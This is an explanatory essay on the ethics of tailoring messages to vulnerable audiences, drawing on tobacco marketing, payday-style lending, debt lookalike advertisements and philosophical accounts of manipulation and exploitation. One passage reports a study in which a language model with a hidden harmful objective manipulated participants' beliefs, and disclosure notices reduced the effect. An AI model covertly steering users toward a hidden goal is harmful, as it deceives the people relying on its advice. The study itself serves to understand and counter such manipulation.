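# Adapting messages to vulnerable audiences without exploiting them

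## What it means to adapt a message to a vulnerable audience

Adapting a message means changing its wording, content, timing or channel to suit the people its sender wants to reach. A clinic does this when it writes to patients in their first language, and so does a lender when it advertises in the last week of the month, when many people's wages have run out. The practice becomes an ethical problem when the audience is vulnerable, because whatever helps a sender reach these people also helps a sender who wants to take advantage of them. For example, health workers study smokers to help them quit, while tobacco companies have studied smokers to keep them buying. Most people would call the first help and the second exploitation, but philosophers disagree about what makes the difference.

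Here, the *sender* is the person or organization on whose behalf a message goes out, even if someone else or a program writes it. For example, a hospital is the sender of its appointment reminders even if an agency or software drafted them. The *audience* is the people the sender wants to reach.

### Choosing an audience and shaping a message for it

Adapting a message usually involves deciding who will get it and what they will get. *Understanding tailoring in communicating about health* (Hawkins, Kreuter and colleagues, 2008) built a framework on these two decisions, and *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies* (ten Klooster, Kip and colleagues, 2024) later used it. Segmentation is how far a sender divides an audience into smaller, more uniform groups, which can range from all women to one person. Customization is how closely the message then reflects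 the relevant characteristics of the people in the group.

Researchers use the related terms inconsistently. Ten Klooster and colleagues collected 28 definitions of "tailoring" and 16 of "personalization" from the literature and from interviews with ten researchers. They found that some definitions contradict each other, since some writers reserve "tailoring" for groups and others for individuals. *Strategies for Effective Public Health Communication in a Complex Information Environment* (Niederdeppe, Boyd and colleagues, 2024) uses "targeting" for subgroups and "tailoring" for individuals, both of which "adaptation" covers.

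A sender can choose an audience without adapting the message to it, or adapt a message without choosing a particular audience. A council that posts its standard leaflet only to residents over 80 has done the first. If it rewrites the leaflet in plainer words and sends it to every household, it has done the second. The difference matters because a complaint may concern only one of these decisions. When a casino writes to people who have just closed their betting accounts, the letter may be bland, but the objection is to the casino's choice of recipients.

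### The levels of adaptation

A campaign against menthol cigarettes in Los Angeles County adapted its message at nearly every level a sender can. *Creating and Implementing a Community-Focused, Culturally Tailored Health Marketing Campaign* (Humphrey, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the county's health department ran it in early 2021 and again in 2023. The department first chose its audience, people who smoked menthols, chiefly Black and Latino men aged 25 to 54.

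Adapting a message's language can mean translating it or making it easier to read. The Los Angeles advertisements ran in English and Spanish. In health, at least, difficult text affects far more people than a lack of translations does. Niederdeppe and colleagues report that nine in ten American adults struggle to find, understand or use health information.

Examples are the people, situations and reasons that a message presents to its readers. Niederdeppe and colleagues note that campaigns to stop teenagers from smoking have at times talked about the price of cigarettes or the industry's tactics instead of disease. Emotional tone can also change while the advice stays the same. The Los Angeles slogans tied menthol to cancer in 2021, but by 2023 they appealed to family and to the smoker's own toughness. Software can choose the tone for each person. One case that ten Klooster and colleagues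 discussed with their interviewees was a virtual-reality treatment for smokers that shows either an encouraging coach or a diagnosis of emphysema, depending on data about the user's emotional responses.

Adapting a message includes choosing when and where it arrives. The Los Angeles team bought slots with radio presenters whom listeners already trusted, and put posters in convenience and liquor stores, where people think about buying cigarettes. The channel also limits what a sender can include. A brochure can hold more detail than a thirty-second commercial, and an email lets the reader reply.

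The benefit of adapting messages is less certain than the practice's popularity suggests. Hawkins and colleagues judged the results of tailoring generally positive but inconsistent. During the campaign's first run in Los Angeles, calls to the state's quitline were 1.9 times the average for the same months of 2018 and 2019 among African American smokers, and 1.8 times among Latino smokers. But the state was also running anti-tobacco advertisements in the same market, and Humphrey and colleagues could not separate the effects of the two.

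### Vulnerability, special need and reduced capacity

A *vulnerability* is a trait or circumstance that makes a person easier to harm or to sway than most adults. The definition compares the person with most adults because everyone is open to some harm. A man arranging his wife's funeral two days after her death is vulnerable, though he may be a shrewd buyer in any other week. The philosopher George Brenkert sorts vulnerabilities into physical, cognitive, motivational and social ones. Palmer and Hedberg set out to rebut his work in *The ethics of marketing to vulnerable populations*.

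How to adapt a message depends on what the vulnerability does to the person. It may create a *special need* but leave judgement intact. In Palmer and Hedberg's example, a saleswoman is selling a panic button, which lets an old person call for help after a fall. She tells a frail customer that falls become more dangerous with age, gives accurate figures and explains what the button does. Her whole pitch is about the customer's vulnerability, but Palmer and Hedberg see nothing wrong with it because the customer can weigh what she hears.

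*Reduced capacity* is a weakened ability to understand, weigh or resist a message, and it can be permanent or temporary. A traveller who has not slept for thirty hours has temporarily reduced capacity when agreeing to insurance options at a car-hire desk. In a variation on their own example, Palmer and Hedberg say that selling the button to the customer would be ethically dubious if she were senile and could not decide rationally even with all the facts, although she would need it just as much.

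A sender can accommodate an audience's reduced capacity or rely on it. *Accommodating* it means shaping a message to help people understand and decide better despite the weakness, as a pharmacist does by printing the dose in large type and asking the patient to repeat it. *Relying* on it means shaping a message so that it succeeds because people understand or decide worse. A firm does this when it sells a forgetful woman a second panic button, counting on her not to remember the one in her bedroom. Many circumstances create both a need and a weakness. Someone in serious debt needs advice, and the fright of a bailiff's letter may leave them less able to compare advisers.

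### Persuasion, manipulation and exploitation

*Persuasion* in the broad sense is any attempt to change what people think or do. In the clearest cases, it works through reasons that a person can consciously evaluate, as Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) put it in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. A friend who points out that your tooth will cost more to fix next year is persuading you to see a dentist.

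*Manipulation* is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's judgement instead of informing it. If the friend sulks for a week until you book the appointment, that is manipulation, even though the advice is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration and heightened fear among the common tactics, and reports no agreement on what unites them. Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, which leaves out nagging because people notice it. Others define it as a kind of trickery, which leaves out peer pressure. Counting every influence that does not work through reasons would be far too broad, since it would include wearing a good suit to a job interview. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body are not obviously manipulative either, even for viewers who learn nothing new from them.

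In some cases, influence seems to work partly because its motive or method is hidden. Smith and colleagues had 488 people seek advice from a language model with a hidden harmful objective. Participants who saw on-screen notices exposing the model's tactics and hidden incentives shifted their beliefs toward that objective 78% less than those who saw none. The notices disclosed both motive and method, so it is unclear which disclosure mattered more.

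*Exploitation* is taking unfair advantage of someone. Not all advantage-taking is unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a chess player who attacks a weak point in an opponent's defence, which is not wrong. It also cites John Locke's case of a ship in distress whose captain must pay 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sells for 100. A garage that charges a stranded motorist fifty times the usual price for a tyre is doing the same on a smaller scale. The motorist may understand the deal perfectly and even be better off for accepting it, so exploitation requires neither manipulation nor a net loss. Manipulation can also occur without exploitation, as in the case of the sulking friend. What makes an advantage unfair is disputed.

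### Three matched pairs

In each pair below, two senders address the same people in similar ways, but most readers will feel that only one is helping.

A man in his late fifties has smoked for forty years and has begun to worry about his lungs. A health department offers him free help to quit, and a cigarette company offers him a low-tar brand. Both senders know from research that smokers his age have this worry. *Older smokers could be the strongest supporters for U.S. government regulation* (Yerger, Cataldo and Malone, 2013) quotes internal company papers on this market. In a 1980 memo, Philip Morris researchers noted that low-tar smokers talked of quitting more than other smokers did but quit less. Brown & Williamson offered its customers a $50 bond for collecting codes from cartons, and its staff called the start of the year "a vulnerable time for smokers", meaning that smokers might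 change brands then. A quit-smoking campaign would have good reason to pick the same weeks, since people also make resolutions at New Year.

Suppose a benefits office writes to a woman who reads with difficulty. In short sentences, it tells her that she may be able to get £40 a week, that she must claim by 31 March, and that she can call a number for someone to fill in the form with her. A lender also writes to her in short sentences, saying she can have £300 today and pay back only £20 a week. She would make thirty payments and repay £600, but the lender prints that total in small grey type below the signature.

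A man behind on his bills searches online for a debt charity by name. The charity's page offers him free advice, but an advertisement above it, with a similar name and similar promises, comes from a firm that will sell his details. In *Dodgy debt companies*, the British consumer organisation Which? reported finding such an advertisement at the top of a search for the charity StepChange, with text implying that the advertiser was StepChange. The charity had complained to Google about 72 advertisements in one year. According to StepChange, firms known as lead generators collect people's details and sell them to commercial companies. The buyers often sell individual voluntary arrangements, which are formal deals to make reduced payments over five or six years and suit only some debtors. The Money Advice Trust advises that genuine debt charities never pass personal information to private companies.

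Both members of every pair single out vulnerable people, so doing that cannot by itself make a message exploitative. In tobacco, the review *Pro-tobacco marketing and anti-tobacco campaigns aimed at vulnerable populations* examines marketing and counter-campaigns for the same eight groups. A ban on addressing those groups would stop the quitline's messages as well as the cigarette marketing.

Borrowing techniques from exploitative advertising does not by itself make a message exploitative. In its campaign to get smokers to quit, the Los Angeles health department deliberately copied the glossy pictures and attractive models that tobacco companies had used to sell menthol cigarettes, and it advertised in shops that sold them.

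A message can be easy to read and still exploit its reader, even though much bad communication is hard to read. The lender's letter is as easy to read as the benefits office's, and it helps the woman understand the weekly payment while the total stays out of sight. In the debt pair, even a close comparison of the two texts might not reveal the problem, since the main difference is who receives the form and what they do with it. Audience, technique and readability may still be useful warning signs, but none of them is enough on its own to show whether a message is exploitative.

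Members of a vulnerable audience can also disagree about what would make marketing to them wrong. Yerger and colleagues showed the same tobacco marketing documents to 76 older smokers and former smokers in ten discussion groups. One man found it insulting that the tobacco companies wanted to keep people like him smoking until they died. Another said that businesses have a right to earn money and that smoking was his own choice.

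Three criteria are the main candidates for drawing the line:

- **Interests:** a message helps if it serves the interests of the people it reaches, and exploits them if it serves the sender at their expense.
- **Weakness:** a message is wrong if it works by relying on a weakness in its audience, whether or not anyone comes to harm, which is close to Brenkert's position.
- **Honesty:** the rules against deception, manipulation and similar abuses that protect every adult are enough for vulnerable people too, although senders must take more care to keep them, as Palmer and Hedberg argue.

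## The view that the audience's interests decide

On the interests view, the health department differs morally from the cigarette company because of what happens to the worried smoker they both write to. How much they know about his worries makes no moral difference by itself.

The best argument for the view is that we judge a message differently when its consequences change, even if its wording stays the same. Philip Morris found that low-tar smokers were less likely to quit than other smokers. Suppose they had been more likely to quit. An advertisement offering the worried man a low-tar brand would then have helped smokers quit, as the quitline does, and fewer people would mind that it also made money. And if the quitline's advice made relapse more likely, the health department would have to withdraw it, however kindly it was worded.

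The view also explains why some cases are worse than others. A letter that leads its reader to lose her home is worse than one that leads her to buy a useless vitamin. And a sender can apply the view without first defining manipulation.

Some marketing scholars hold their own field to a similar standard. Grier and Kumanyika (2010) say that marketing generally aims to create perceptions of value, which prompt people to buy voluntarily. But a smoker can see value in a cigarette that shortens his life. *Marketing's Moral Myopia* (2026) argues that the marketing of tobacco and alcohol is hard to reconcile with the American Marketing Association's definition of marketing, which emphasises creating value for customers and society.

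### Motive, effect and the division of gains

"Serving people's interests" can refer to what the sender wants, what the message is likely to do, or how the sender and audience share the gains. These meanings are easy to confuse, and they can lead to different verdicts.

On the motive version, a message is exploitative if the sender means to profit from its audience without caring what happens to them. This fits the way people assign blame. A man who sells sugar pills to cancer patients as a cure is a swindler even if one of them recovers. But plenty of harm involves no bad motive. According to *Vulnerability exposed*, research for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, many of the bad outcomes vulnerable customers suffer appear to be unintentional. A bank that keeps addressing letters about a joint account to a husband who has died means his widow no harm, but she may still miss an overdraft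 warning.

On the effect version, what counts is whether the message is likely to leave its audience better or worse off than sending nothing would. Senders have to go by likely effects because they decide before they know the result. They also have to consider more than the typical reader. Suppose a bank offers 1,000 students an overdraft by text message. It saves 900 of them £30 each in late fees, but it starts the other 100 on a debt that costs them £400 each. Most of the students gain, but the group as a whole loses £13,000.

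The same message can have a worse expected effect on a vulnerable audience than on the general public. According to the FCA's *Weighing the cost of vulnerability*, vulnerable consumers may be easier targets for mis-selling and scams, and a loss may do more damage to someone already in difficulty. European law also partly considers effects, since the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely.

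A sender exploits people under the division version if it keeps too much of the gain, even if it leaves them better off. Under the effect version, the stranded motorist who overpays for a tyre seems to have no complaint, because the garage gets him home.

The cigarette company fails every version of the interests view. It aims to make a sale, the smoker's health suffers, and the company profits from a deal that leaves him worse off. Tobacco is therefore a persuasive example of the view, but it does little to show which version is right.

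### Deals that benefit both sides

Philosophers have written most about deals like the motorist's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on exploitation, cases that leave the victim worse off are less of a puzzle, because they usually involve fraud or coercion, and the harm alone may be enough to make them wrong. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who co-wrote an earlier edition of the entry, pointed out that some exploitation seems to benefit both sides. For example, a hiker lost in the desert might pay $1,000 for a bottle of water. She gains from the deal because she values her life at more than that, but she gains less than she would have at a fair price. Whether the seller has harmed her depends on whether we compare her position with no deal or with a fair one.

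A fair price is hard to define. Wertheimer proposes the price that something would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market where both sides are fully informed and neither is under undue pressure. At that price, neither side takes special unfair advantage of the other's decision-making or of vulnerabilities in the other's situation. Wertheimer acknowledged that such a price may be non-exploitative without being just, as when a poor family pays an ordinary market rent and has too little left for food.

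### A loan on which both sides gain

Suppose the lender offering £300 for thirty weekly payments of £20 had printed the £600 total in large type, and the woman understood it. She needs the money to repair her car. Without the car she would lose £650 in wages and bus fares over the thirty weeks, so she would be willing to repay up to £650. The lender needs at least £340 to cover the loan, its paperwork and the risk that she will not pay. Any repayment between £340 and £650 benefits them both, with a total gain of £310 to divide between them.

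| She repays | She gains | The lender gains |
|---|---|---|
| £600 (the lender's offer) | £50 | £260 |
| £495 (an equal split) | £155 | £155 |
| £380 (an assumed competitive price) | £270 | £40 |

The offer leaves her £50 better off than she would be with no loan, but £220 worse off than she would be at the competitive price. On Wertheimer's account, that £220 is the unfair part of the lender's gain. The lender could dispute the figure, since the competitive market is hypothetical and its price cannot be looked up. If many borrowers with her record default, even a competitive lender might have to charge £560, which would reduce the overcharge to £40.

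The lender might also ask why her urgent need should count at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who forgets her lunch and will therefore pay more for a sandwich. Her hunger puts pressure on her, but the sale is not unfair. Pressure seems to make a price unfair only when it is severe or comes from the wrong source, such as a thief who took her lunch.

Splitting the gain equally would avoid guessing about imaginary markets, but it gives strange results when someone is desperate. If the car repair saved the woman a job worth £5,000 to her, she would receive £4,400 of a £4,660 gain even at the lender's price. She would then be exploiting the lender under the equal-split rule. Similarly, if the hiker values her life at a million dollars, she gets 99.9% of the gain from her $1,000 bottle of water.

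The philosophers Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder ask instead whether a deal gives people enough to meet their basic needs. For the borrower, the question is whether she can still buy food after paying £20 a week. The test picks out the cases that most deserve attention, but it misses unfair deals between well-off people, such as when one rich man buys another's yacht for far too little.

Instead of defending the price, the lender could argue that it had no duty to lend to her at all, and that the letter can't be worse than silence because she would be £50 poorer without it. Philosophers call this the non-worseness claim. It covers deals that both sides agree to and gain from, that hurt nobody else, and that the stronger side had a right to refuse. Traders who sell generators at inflated prices after a natural disaster could make the same defence. Most theorists of exploitation doubt the claim,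 and in this case the lender had a third option, which was to offer the loan for £500 and still make £160. But the claim is a reason to be careful about banning such letters, because a ban might cost the woman her £50 and put nothing in its place.

### Why the cause of a weak position may matter

Palmer and Hedberg describe a starker bargain. A traveller called Allan finds a man sinking in quicksand. Allan lacks the proper equipment and would run a small risk of falling in himself, so he offers to help only if the man becomes his servant for life. The man agrees, and Allan pulls him out. Both gain, since the man presumably prefers servitude to death, but Allan's behaviour is still appalling. The effect version cannot explain why if the only comparison is with leaving the man to sink.

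In less extreme cases, it may matter how the weaker party got into trouble. Palmer and Hedberg quote two examples from Altman and Wellman about a taxi company on the road from Jericho to Jerusalem. In one, many walkers are so tired by the halfway point that they will gladly pay a high fare for the rest of the journey. In the other, the owner sets up her stand halfway because she knows a gang regularly attacks people on the road and breaks their legs. Altman and Wellman accept high fares for the tired walkers but not for the injured ones. They think it is wrong to profit from prices that people accept only because they are victims of injustice.

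Philosophers disagree about how far to take this idea. Hillel Steiner thinks exploitation always depends on an earlier injustice, so a very low wage is not exploitative if the worker simply lacks valuable skills. Robert Goodin thinks the source of a vulnerability is irrelevant, because we ought to protect vulnerable people however they became vulnerable.

Matt Zwolinski's examples count against Steiner. If a woman gets stranded in the desert through her own poor planning, a rescuer who demands everything she owns still exploits her. A builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house exploits nobody, even though an arsonist burned it down. Palmer and Hedberg similarly concede that Allan would still seem despicable if the man had ignored signs warning of quicksand. The cause of someone's weakness probably affects how much others may gain from it, but some terms are bad enough to be exploitative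 whatever the cause.

The case against a message is much stronger when its sender helped to create the audience's weakness. A lender that writes to people whose employer has stolen their wages is like the taxi owner. A cigarette company is worse, and more like a taxi company that pays the gang, because its own product caused the craving that keeps its customers buying.

### What the public objects to

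Non-philosophers also seem to care about harm to the audience. Smith and Cooper-Martin (1997), in *Ethics and Target Marketing*, studied how people judge marketing strategies that combine more or less harmful products with more or less vulnerable consumers. They found public disquiet about both factors, with boycotts among the likely responses. The concern extended beyond "sin" products, such as alcohol and tobacco, to "non-sin" products, and it grew when the consumers seemed more vulnerable.

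The interests view can explain this pattern, since the same product may do more harm to a vulnerable buyer. But so can the view that relying on a weakness is wrong in itself. To tell the two explanations apart, a study would have to vary harm separately from the marketing practice. Leszczyńska's *Public Perception and Unfair Trade Practices in the Digital Era* came closer to this with an experiment using short descriptions of online marketing. Participants found practices that led to a loss of privacy less acceptable than harmless ones, as the interests view would predict. But they also condemned some practices more than a neutral design, whether or not any harm followed.

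Laczniak, Lusch and Strang used four descriptions of a marketing strategy that differed only in the product. People's ethical judgements depended on the product, which again suggests that they care about more than technique. They also judged the strategy more harshly for "social goods" than for traditional economic ones, so they may not be much more lenient towards a sender with a worthy purpose.

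People may not judge harm well. Jones and Middleton (2007), in *Ethical Decision-Making by Consumers*, tested whether participants could tell how harmful a product was from its label alone, and whether they could recognise more and less vulnerable consumers. Without a cue, participants could tell sin products from others and noticed differences in vulnerability, but they were much worse at distinguishing high from low levels of harm or vulnerability. They judged only four of 18 targeting strategies unethical, a much smaller share than in Smith and Cooper-Martin's study.

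This does not refute the interests view, because a message can harm people who do not notice the harm. But it means public complaints are a poor way to find exploitative messages, since a loan on terrible terms, for example, can look much like any other loan.

### Mixed motives, honest mistakes and kind lies

A firm that sells nicotine patches may want its customers to quit smoking, and it certainly wants their money. If any selfish motive made a message exploitative, the firm's advertisements would be as bad as a cigarette company's. Palmer and Hedberg mention a parent who saves on dental bills by getting her children to floss, and nobody thinks she is merely using them.

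Defenders of the motive version can reply that a sender's concern for its audience must be real but need not be its only motive. But an outsider cannot easily measure concern. A more practical test is what the firm does when its income and the smoker's interests conflict. Suppose a smoker needs patches for ten weeks, and the firm's emails urge him to use them for a year. The firm's motives are the same as before, but if he follows the emails, he pays for forty-two weeks of patches he does not need. A mixed motive is therefore a good reason to check a message closely, but not enough to condemn it.

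Honest mistakes are a problem for anyone who judges messages by their actual results. Suppose a health service writes to everyone over 75 recommending a daily pill that the best trials support, and a later trial finds that the pill causes internal bleeding. The letter has harmed people, but it would be odd to say the service exploited them. Defenders of the effect version can agree, as long as they judge the letter by the evidence available when the service sent it.

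That defence should not protect a sender who avoids finding out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Benjamin Ferguson holds that a person exploits someone by gaining unfairly from them when he believes, or ought to believe, that the gain wrongs them. A supplement company that never reads the trials on its own pills would have no excuse. In *Consumer interests and the ethical implications of marketing*, Cui and Choudhury (2003) likewise call on marketers to assess consumers' interests before they launch a programme.

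Better evidence will not settle every disagreement about what is good for people. One smoker in Yerger and colleagues' discussion groups said that smoking was his own choice. Cigarette advertising may serve his interests if they are whatever he wants now, but if they consist only of his health, a sender could override his wishes for his own good. A defender of the interests view can instead ask what he would want with full information and no craving. But a company whose profits depend on the answer is badly placed to work it out for him.

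Well-meant manipulation is the hardest case for the view. Suppose a nurse tells a smoker that his scan shows early damage and that this is his last chance to quit, when in fact the scan was clear. He quits and lives ten years longer. The nurse wanted to help him, he is better off, and she has gained nothing, so she has not exploited him on any version of the view. But she has still lied to a frightened man about his health. Campaigns that frighten smokers with accurate pictures raise a milder form of the same worry.

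One reply is that the interests view covers only exploitation, and the nurse committed a different wrong. This is consistent, but it means that a message can pass the test and still be unacceptable. Another is to count long-term effects, since a patient who discovers the lie may stop trusting nurses. *Marketing Ethics*, a text on social marketing (the promotion of behaviour such as exercise and vaccination), warns that unethical practice may jeopardise future programmes. But if loss of trust were the only objection, a nurse who was sure never to be caught would have done nothing wrong.

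The view is more plausible for young children. Palmer and Hedberg imagine a marketer who takes advantage of children's immaturity to promote healthy food to them, purely for their benefit. They argue that she still treats the children with proper respect. Parents do something similar when they pretend a spoonful of peas is an aeroplane.

An adult smoker has a stronger claim to decide for himself, and defenders of the interests view can account for that claim. They can say that people have an interest in making up their own minds with accurate information, so the nurse damaged one of her patient's interests while serving another. This is probably their best reply, but it means the view no longer spares senders from having to know what manipulation is, which was one of its main attractions. To tell whether a message damages this interest, a sender has to ask whether it bypasses people's judgement.

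## The view that relying on a weakness is wrong in itself

A nurse who lies to a frightened smoker may add ten years to his life, and defenders of the interests view struggle to explain what she did wrong. On the weakness view, she used his fear to bypass his judgement, which was wrong even if the result was good. The best-known defence of this view in marketing is George Brenkert's *Marketing and the Vulnerable* (1998).

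### Who counts as specially vulnerable

Brenkert limits his argument to people he calls specially vulnerable. Their vulnerability must set them apart from normal adults, come from factors largely beyond their control, and make them more susceptible to harm by others. It may be physical, such as an allergy; cognitive, such as senility or a child's immaturity; motivational, as in grief or grave illness; or social, as in poverty.

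The condition about control excludes some people who are easy to cheat. A man who gets drunk before he goes to buy a car is responsible for being drunk, so he is not specially vulnerable in Brenkert's sense. A smoker is harder to classify because he chose to start, perhaps at fifteen, but does not choose the craving he still has forty years later.

Brenkert also separates the specially vulnerable from people who are merely disadvantaged. He thinks the specially vulnerable are much less able than other customers to protect their own interests, and sometimes even to recognise them. Palmer and Hedberg suggest that he would count unusually tall people as merely disadvantaged. A tall man has few shops to choose from and may pay more for a shirt, but he can judge the shirt as well as anyone.

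Brenkert accepts that firms may sell to vulnerable people. Old and grieving people, for example, need various goods and benefit from hearing about them. He objects to making the sale by relying on their weakness, which he thinks is unfair to them "regardless of whether they are actually harmed". Suppose a firm telephones people with early dementia in the evening, when they are most confused, and sells them good blankets at a fair price. The blankets arrive and the buyers like them. On the effect version of the interests view, nothing has gone wrong. Brenkert would say that the firm treated its customers unfairly, and that a regulator who looked only for harmed customers would miss the unfairness.

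He gives two reasons. One is that people have little or no control over the features the firm uses. The other is that a firm that sells to people who cannot evaluate its product is using them merely as a means to its own ends, even if the sales raise total welfare and leave nobody dissatisfied. Palmer and Hedberg reject both. The second reason, at least, is in line with other philosophical work, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports few, if any, defences of the claim that manipulation is wrong only when it harms someone.

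### Goodin on duties to the vulnerable

In *Protecting the Vulnerable*, Robert Goodin gives a reason why a sender might owe more to vulnerable strangers than to other strangers. He thinks the duties we usually consider strongest, to family, friends and people we have made promises to, come from a more general responsibility that also covers strangers. *The Vulnerability Principle*, a blog post about the book, summarizes his view that we have special responsibilities to protect other people's interests to the extent that they are specially vulnerable to, or dependent on, our choices. A lender writing to a woman who reads with difficulty would have such a responsibility, because its choice of layout largely determines what she will learn about the loan. If it prints the total where she will not find it, it profits from a weakness it ought to protect her against.

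Goodin's principle supports Brenkert only in part. It protects people's interests, so it does not obviously rule out the blanket calls, which harmed no one's interests. The two philosophers also disagree about the drunk car buyer, because Goodin would protect him no matter how he became vulnerable.

Ferguson (2015), in *Exploitation and Disadvantage*, objects that a duty of this kind creates a moral hazard, meaning that people have less reason to avoid a risk when others will bear the consequences. If lenders must be lenient with borrowers however they got into debt, some borrowers may be less careful. This objection is somewhat plausible for loans but much weaker for letters in plain language, since nobody would avoid learning to read in order to receive them.

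### Hidden influence and faulty reasons

Philosophers who write about manipulation offer Brenkert more help, because they try to explain how a message can wrong someone without harming him. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. Someone who hears an argument can weigh it, and someone robbed at gunpoint knows why he is handing over his wallet. But a person under hidden influence does not know what is moving him, so his decision is not fully his own. On this account, manipulation usually works by exploiting a weakness, but it counts as manipulation because the influence is hidden.

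Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, thinks instead that there are standards for our beliefs, desires and emotions. For example, beliefs should be true, and emotions should fit the situation. On his account, to manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these standards.

Susser and colleagues use two cases to argue against Noggle. In both, you love martinis but shouldn't drink. In the first, your friends keep putting the finest martinis in front of you until you have one. In the second, other friends know that you worry about your weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. You read the articles, suspect nothing and stay sober. Susser and colleagues say that only the second group manipulated you, even though they led you to a choice you think is better. On Noggle's account, the first group seems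 to have manipulated you, because they made you want something you had no good reason to want, while the second group only gave you true beliefs.

The disagreement matters because much of the pressure on vulnerable people is open. When Uber drivers tried to stop work, the app might tell them they were $10 away from earning $330. Susser and colleagues say this plays on people's preoccupation with goals but is not manipulation, since drivers can see what the message is for. They would worry if the app secretly timed its messages to drivers' bills. On Noggle's account, the message could be wrong as it stands, because an arbitrary total does not deserve so much of a tired driver's attention.

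According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Noggle has since broadened his account to cover pressure. He now says manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and that giving in to pressure against one's better judgement is one kind of mistake. A debtor makes this mistake when, on the fifth phone call, he agrees to a payment he knows he cannot afford. Susser and colleagues would say that the caller coerced him if he could not resist, and that he acted on a bad reason if he could. But it is often impossible to tell whether an exhausted or frightened person could have resisted.

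The accounts differ widely on the blanket calls. Brenkert objects because the firm used its customers' confusion. Susser and colleagues could object because the customers did not know why the phone rang at that hour. Noggle's account gives little ground for complaint if a customer was cold, wanted a blanket and believed nothing false about it. Joel Rudinow's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also covers, is closest to Brenkert's view. He counts an influence as manipulative if it works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness.

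### Accommodating a weakness and relying on it

Senders can still take a weakness into account without relying on it. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about detecting when users as young as fourteen felt "worthless" or "insecure". Susser and colleagues call advertising aimed at such moments clearly manipulative, though Facebook denied offering it. But a company with the same information could show the teenager a counsellor's number, or hold back advertisements until the mood had passed. That would accommodate the weakness, because she would then decide more as she would on a better day. An advertiser who pays to reach her while she feels worthless is relying on the weakness, and would lose sales if she felt better.

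Much the same is true of nudges, which are small changes to the way a choice is presented. Susser and colleagues think most nudges recommended by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who invented the idea, are open and correct people's weaknesses. Other nudges exploit those weaknesses. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to an operation if they hear that 90% survive than if they hear that 10% die. A surgeon has to mention one figure first, and some defenders of nudging conclude that there is nothing wrong with choosing the more persuasive one.

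The Stanford Encyclopedia responds with an analogy to a crowded underground train. Passengers cannot help bumping into each other, but that does not entitle a man to shove a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. Similarly, a surgeon who mentions only the survival rate to get a patient's signature is relying on the weakness, while one who says that 90 patients in 100 live and 10 die has accommodated it as well as anyone can.

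A sender can rely on a weakness without meaning to. Suppose the lender tests twenty layouts of its letter and keeps the one that brings in the most loans, which happens to show the total in small grey type. No employee decided to mislead anyone. The philosopher Marcia Baron holds that wanting a result and being reckless about how one gets it is enough for manipulation, even without an intention to mislead. So to find out whether the letter relies on its readers' weakness, we have to look at why it succeeds.

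### The restored-capacity test

One way to do this is to ask whether a message would still succeed if its audience could understand and weigh it fully. The *restored-capacity test* is this reference's own formulation, but it has relatives in philosophy. Allen Wood, whom Susser and colleagues quote, says that manipulation disrupts the ways of choosing that people would endorse if they considered the matter lucidly and without error. The test has five steps:

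1. Decide what counts as success for the sender, such as a signed loan or a call to a quitline.
2. Identify the weakness that might be affecting the response, such as poor reading, fright or confusion.
3. Imagine the same readers without the weakness. They understand what they would get, what it would cost, who is writing and what will happen if they respond. They have enough time and calm to think it over. Their needs, wishes and income stay the same.
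4. Estimate how many of them would respond.
5. Compare this with the number who respond now. If far fewer would respond, the message relies on the weakness. If about as many or more would, it does not.

The table applies the test to the smoker, the woman who reads with difficulty and the man in debt. All the percentages are invented.

| Message | What counts as success | Response from readers who fully understand | Response from readers who do not |
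|---|---|---|---|
| Quitline's offer | A call | 12% | 8% |
| Low-tar advertisement | A change of brand | 3% | 15% |
| Benefits letter | A claim | 60% | 40% |
| Loan letter | A signed loan | 5% | 20% |
| Debt charity's page | A request for advice | 30% | 24% |
| Lookalike advertisement | A completed form | 2% | 18% |

Suppose the lender writes to 1,000 women, of whom 700 do not fully understand the letter. It makes 155 loans, 140 of them to those 700 women and 15 to the other 300. If all 1,000 understood, it would make only 50, so about two thirds of its business depends on misunderstanding. The benefits office gets 460 claims from the same 1,000 women and would get 600 if they all understood its letter. The office therefore gains from making its letter clearer, whereas the lender would lose business.

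In the loan case, readers need to understand a number already in the letter. In the low-tar cigarette case, they need to understand Philip Morris's finding that the people who smoke them quit less, and in the debt case, who placed the advertisement. If calm, careful people fall for the advertisement's disguise as often as frightened debtors do, the advertisement does not rely on any special weakness, and ordinary rules against deception are enough to show that it is wrong.

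Real response rates would need careful interpretation, because women who understand the loan letter may also be better off, and some of them may turn the loan down because they don't need £300. The lender or its regulator could address this by sending a randomly chosen half of the women a version with the total in large type. Smith and colleagues' notices about their language model's tactics allowed a similar comparison.

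### Needs that leave judgement intact

The test keeps people's needs fixed because the weakness view makes little sense otherwise. Brenkert says that marketers may not rely on people's vulnerabilities, and Palmer and Hedberg object that nobody could sell a panic button without relying on the frailty of old people. If Brenkert's rule covers special needs, they are right, and the rule would forbid selling old people the useful things he says marketers may sell them.

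The rule is easier to defend if it covers only reduced capacity. A frail woman with excellent judgement would still want the button after hearing accurate figures about falls, so the saleswoman passes the test. If we also imagined her without the frailty, the woman would have no use for the button, and an honest sale would look like exploitation.

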